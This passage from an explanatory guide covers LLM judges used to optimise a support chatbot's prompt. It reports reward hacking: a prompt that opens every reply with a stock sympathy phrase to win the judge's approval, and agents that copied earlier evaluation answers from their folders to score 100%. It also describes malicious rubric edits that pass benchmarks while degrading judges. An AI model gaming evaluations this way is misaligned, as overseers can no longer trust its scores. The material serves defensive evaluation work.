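Suppose the shop's judge wrongly accepts any stock phrase of sympathy as reassurance. The old chatbot seldom used such phrases, so the error hardly affected agreement on the held-out set. An optimiser then compares three prompts for the chatbot on 100 customer messages:

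| Chatbot's prompt | Replies the judge passes | Replies the support lead would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 80 | 78 |
| Offers to ring the courier | 85 | 84 |
| Opens every reply with "I completely understand how you feel" | 93 | 70 |

The optimiser chooses the last prompt, which is the worst of the three. The judge was accurate on the old replies, but optimisation changed the replies and made a rare error common. A longer search makes this more likely, because it gives the optimiser more chances to find a weakness.

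Wahi describes an agent that scored higher after a change made its wording match the judge's phrasing, although it was no better at finding defects. Other agents found earlier evaluation results in their working folders and copied the answers. Those runs scored 100%, while runs without copying on the same six test suites scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. A chatbot that can read files should therefore have no access to the judge's memory or the test labels.

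Comparing two judges' scores during optimisation can reveal reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the judge used in training with a stronger judge from another model family every 20 training steps. A more lenient judge would give higher scores throughout, but leniency can't explain why its scores rise while the other judge's fall. In the shop's case, a second judge would need the support lead's corrections to apply the lead's standards, but it might then make the same mistakes as the first. It is better to have the lead compare old and new replies without knowing which are which.

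The team should also read the new prompt. An advantage of optimising a prompt instead of training the chatbot is that people can read the result and easily notice an exploit, such as an instruction to open every reply with the same phrase. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) measures how often a model's prompt or written reasoning openly describes the exploit.

### Rubric edits that pass the usual test

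An edit that preserves the judge's measured agreement can still change the standards it applies to other data. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) edited the rubrics of judges that choose the better of two responses. They checked each edited rubric on a benchmark, then measured the judge's accuracy against human preferences on different data. Some edits left benchmark accuracy about the same or slightly higher but lowered accuracy on the other data by up to 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness.

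Human reviewers tended to prefer the edited rubrics, so reading the rubrics was not a reliable defence. The effect also spread to models trained on the choices the judge made with the edited rubrics. When another language model compared their responses with those of models trained with the original rubric, it preferred theirs only 24% to 43% of the time.

The largest losses came from edits that the researchers deliberately selected to cause harm, so they don't indicate the typical loss. When Ding and colleagues tuned the rubric only to do well on the benchmark, the main judge's accuracy on the other data changed by −4.7 to +2.4 points. Random rewrites lowered it by 2.1 to 4.7 points. Accidental drift therefore seems smaller, but still large enough to cancel a modest gain from alignment.

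Worked examples, a vote among three judges and a second benchmark usually reduced the damage but didn't reliably remove it. In the worst case, the edited rubric passed the checks on both benchmarks, but the full 27.9-point loss remained.

Adding a distilled rule also changes the rubric. If most of the shop's held-out replies are about parcels, a new rule could make the judge's verdicts on refunds worse without changing the test results. The test replies need to cover every kind of message the judge handles, and the shop should restrict who can change the rubric or the memory.

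### Practical safeguards

*Records of origin.* Each rule should list its source records, the date, and any follow-up answers from the expert. For each verdict, the team should log the rules and records in the judge's prompt so that they can trace a strange verdict to its cause. Databricks suggests registering an aligned judge under a new name, with the date and the number of traces used. This matters when comparing pass rates over time, because alignment can lower the pass rate even if the replies are no worse. *Judge Alignment & Prompt Optimization* describes lower scores after alignment as expected and correct, but an overly broad rule would also lower them.

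*A fixed regression set* is a collection of replies with settled labels on which the team runs the judge after every change to the rules, records or model. It should include a reply for each important rule and a similar one to which the rule doesn't apply, such as the locked-out customer and the routine password reset. Like the held-out replies, these must stay out of the memory, but the two sets must be separate because the team will fix the errors it finds on the regression set.

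*Fresh expert labels.* A fixed set can't reveal problems with new kinds of messages. The support lead could label 20 randomly chosen current replies each month without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge's true agreement with the lead is still 85%, they will disagree on seven or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time, so seven is a reasonable threshold for investigating. But if agreement has fallen to 65%, one month's sample will reach that threshold only 58% of the time, so the team should also look at the total over several months.

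*Access limits on private records.* A distilled rule can reveal private information even if it leaves out names. Databricks gives the example of a memory about which tables to combine for a certain company, which could disclose confidential interest in acquiring it. The shop's rule "Don't promise Harbour Clinic a refund until the contract dispute is over" would reveal the dispute to anyone who could read it. MemAlign puts every rule in every prompt, so restricting access to the original record wouldn't keep the rule private, and the judge might repeat it when explaining a verdict on a reply to another customer. The shop should keep such records out of the shared memory, or give them to a separate judge whose prompts and explanations only authorized people can read.
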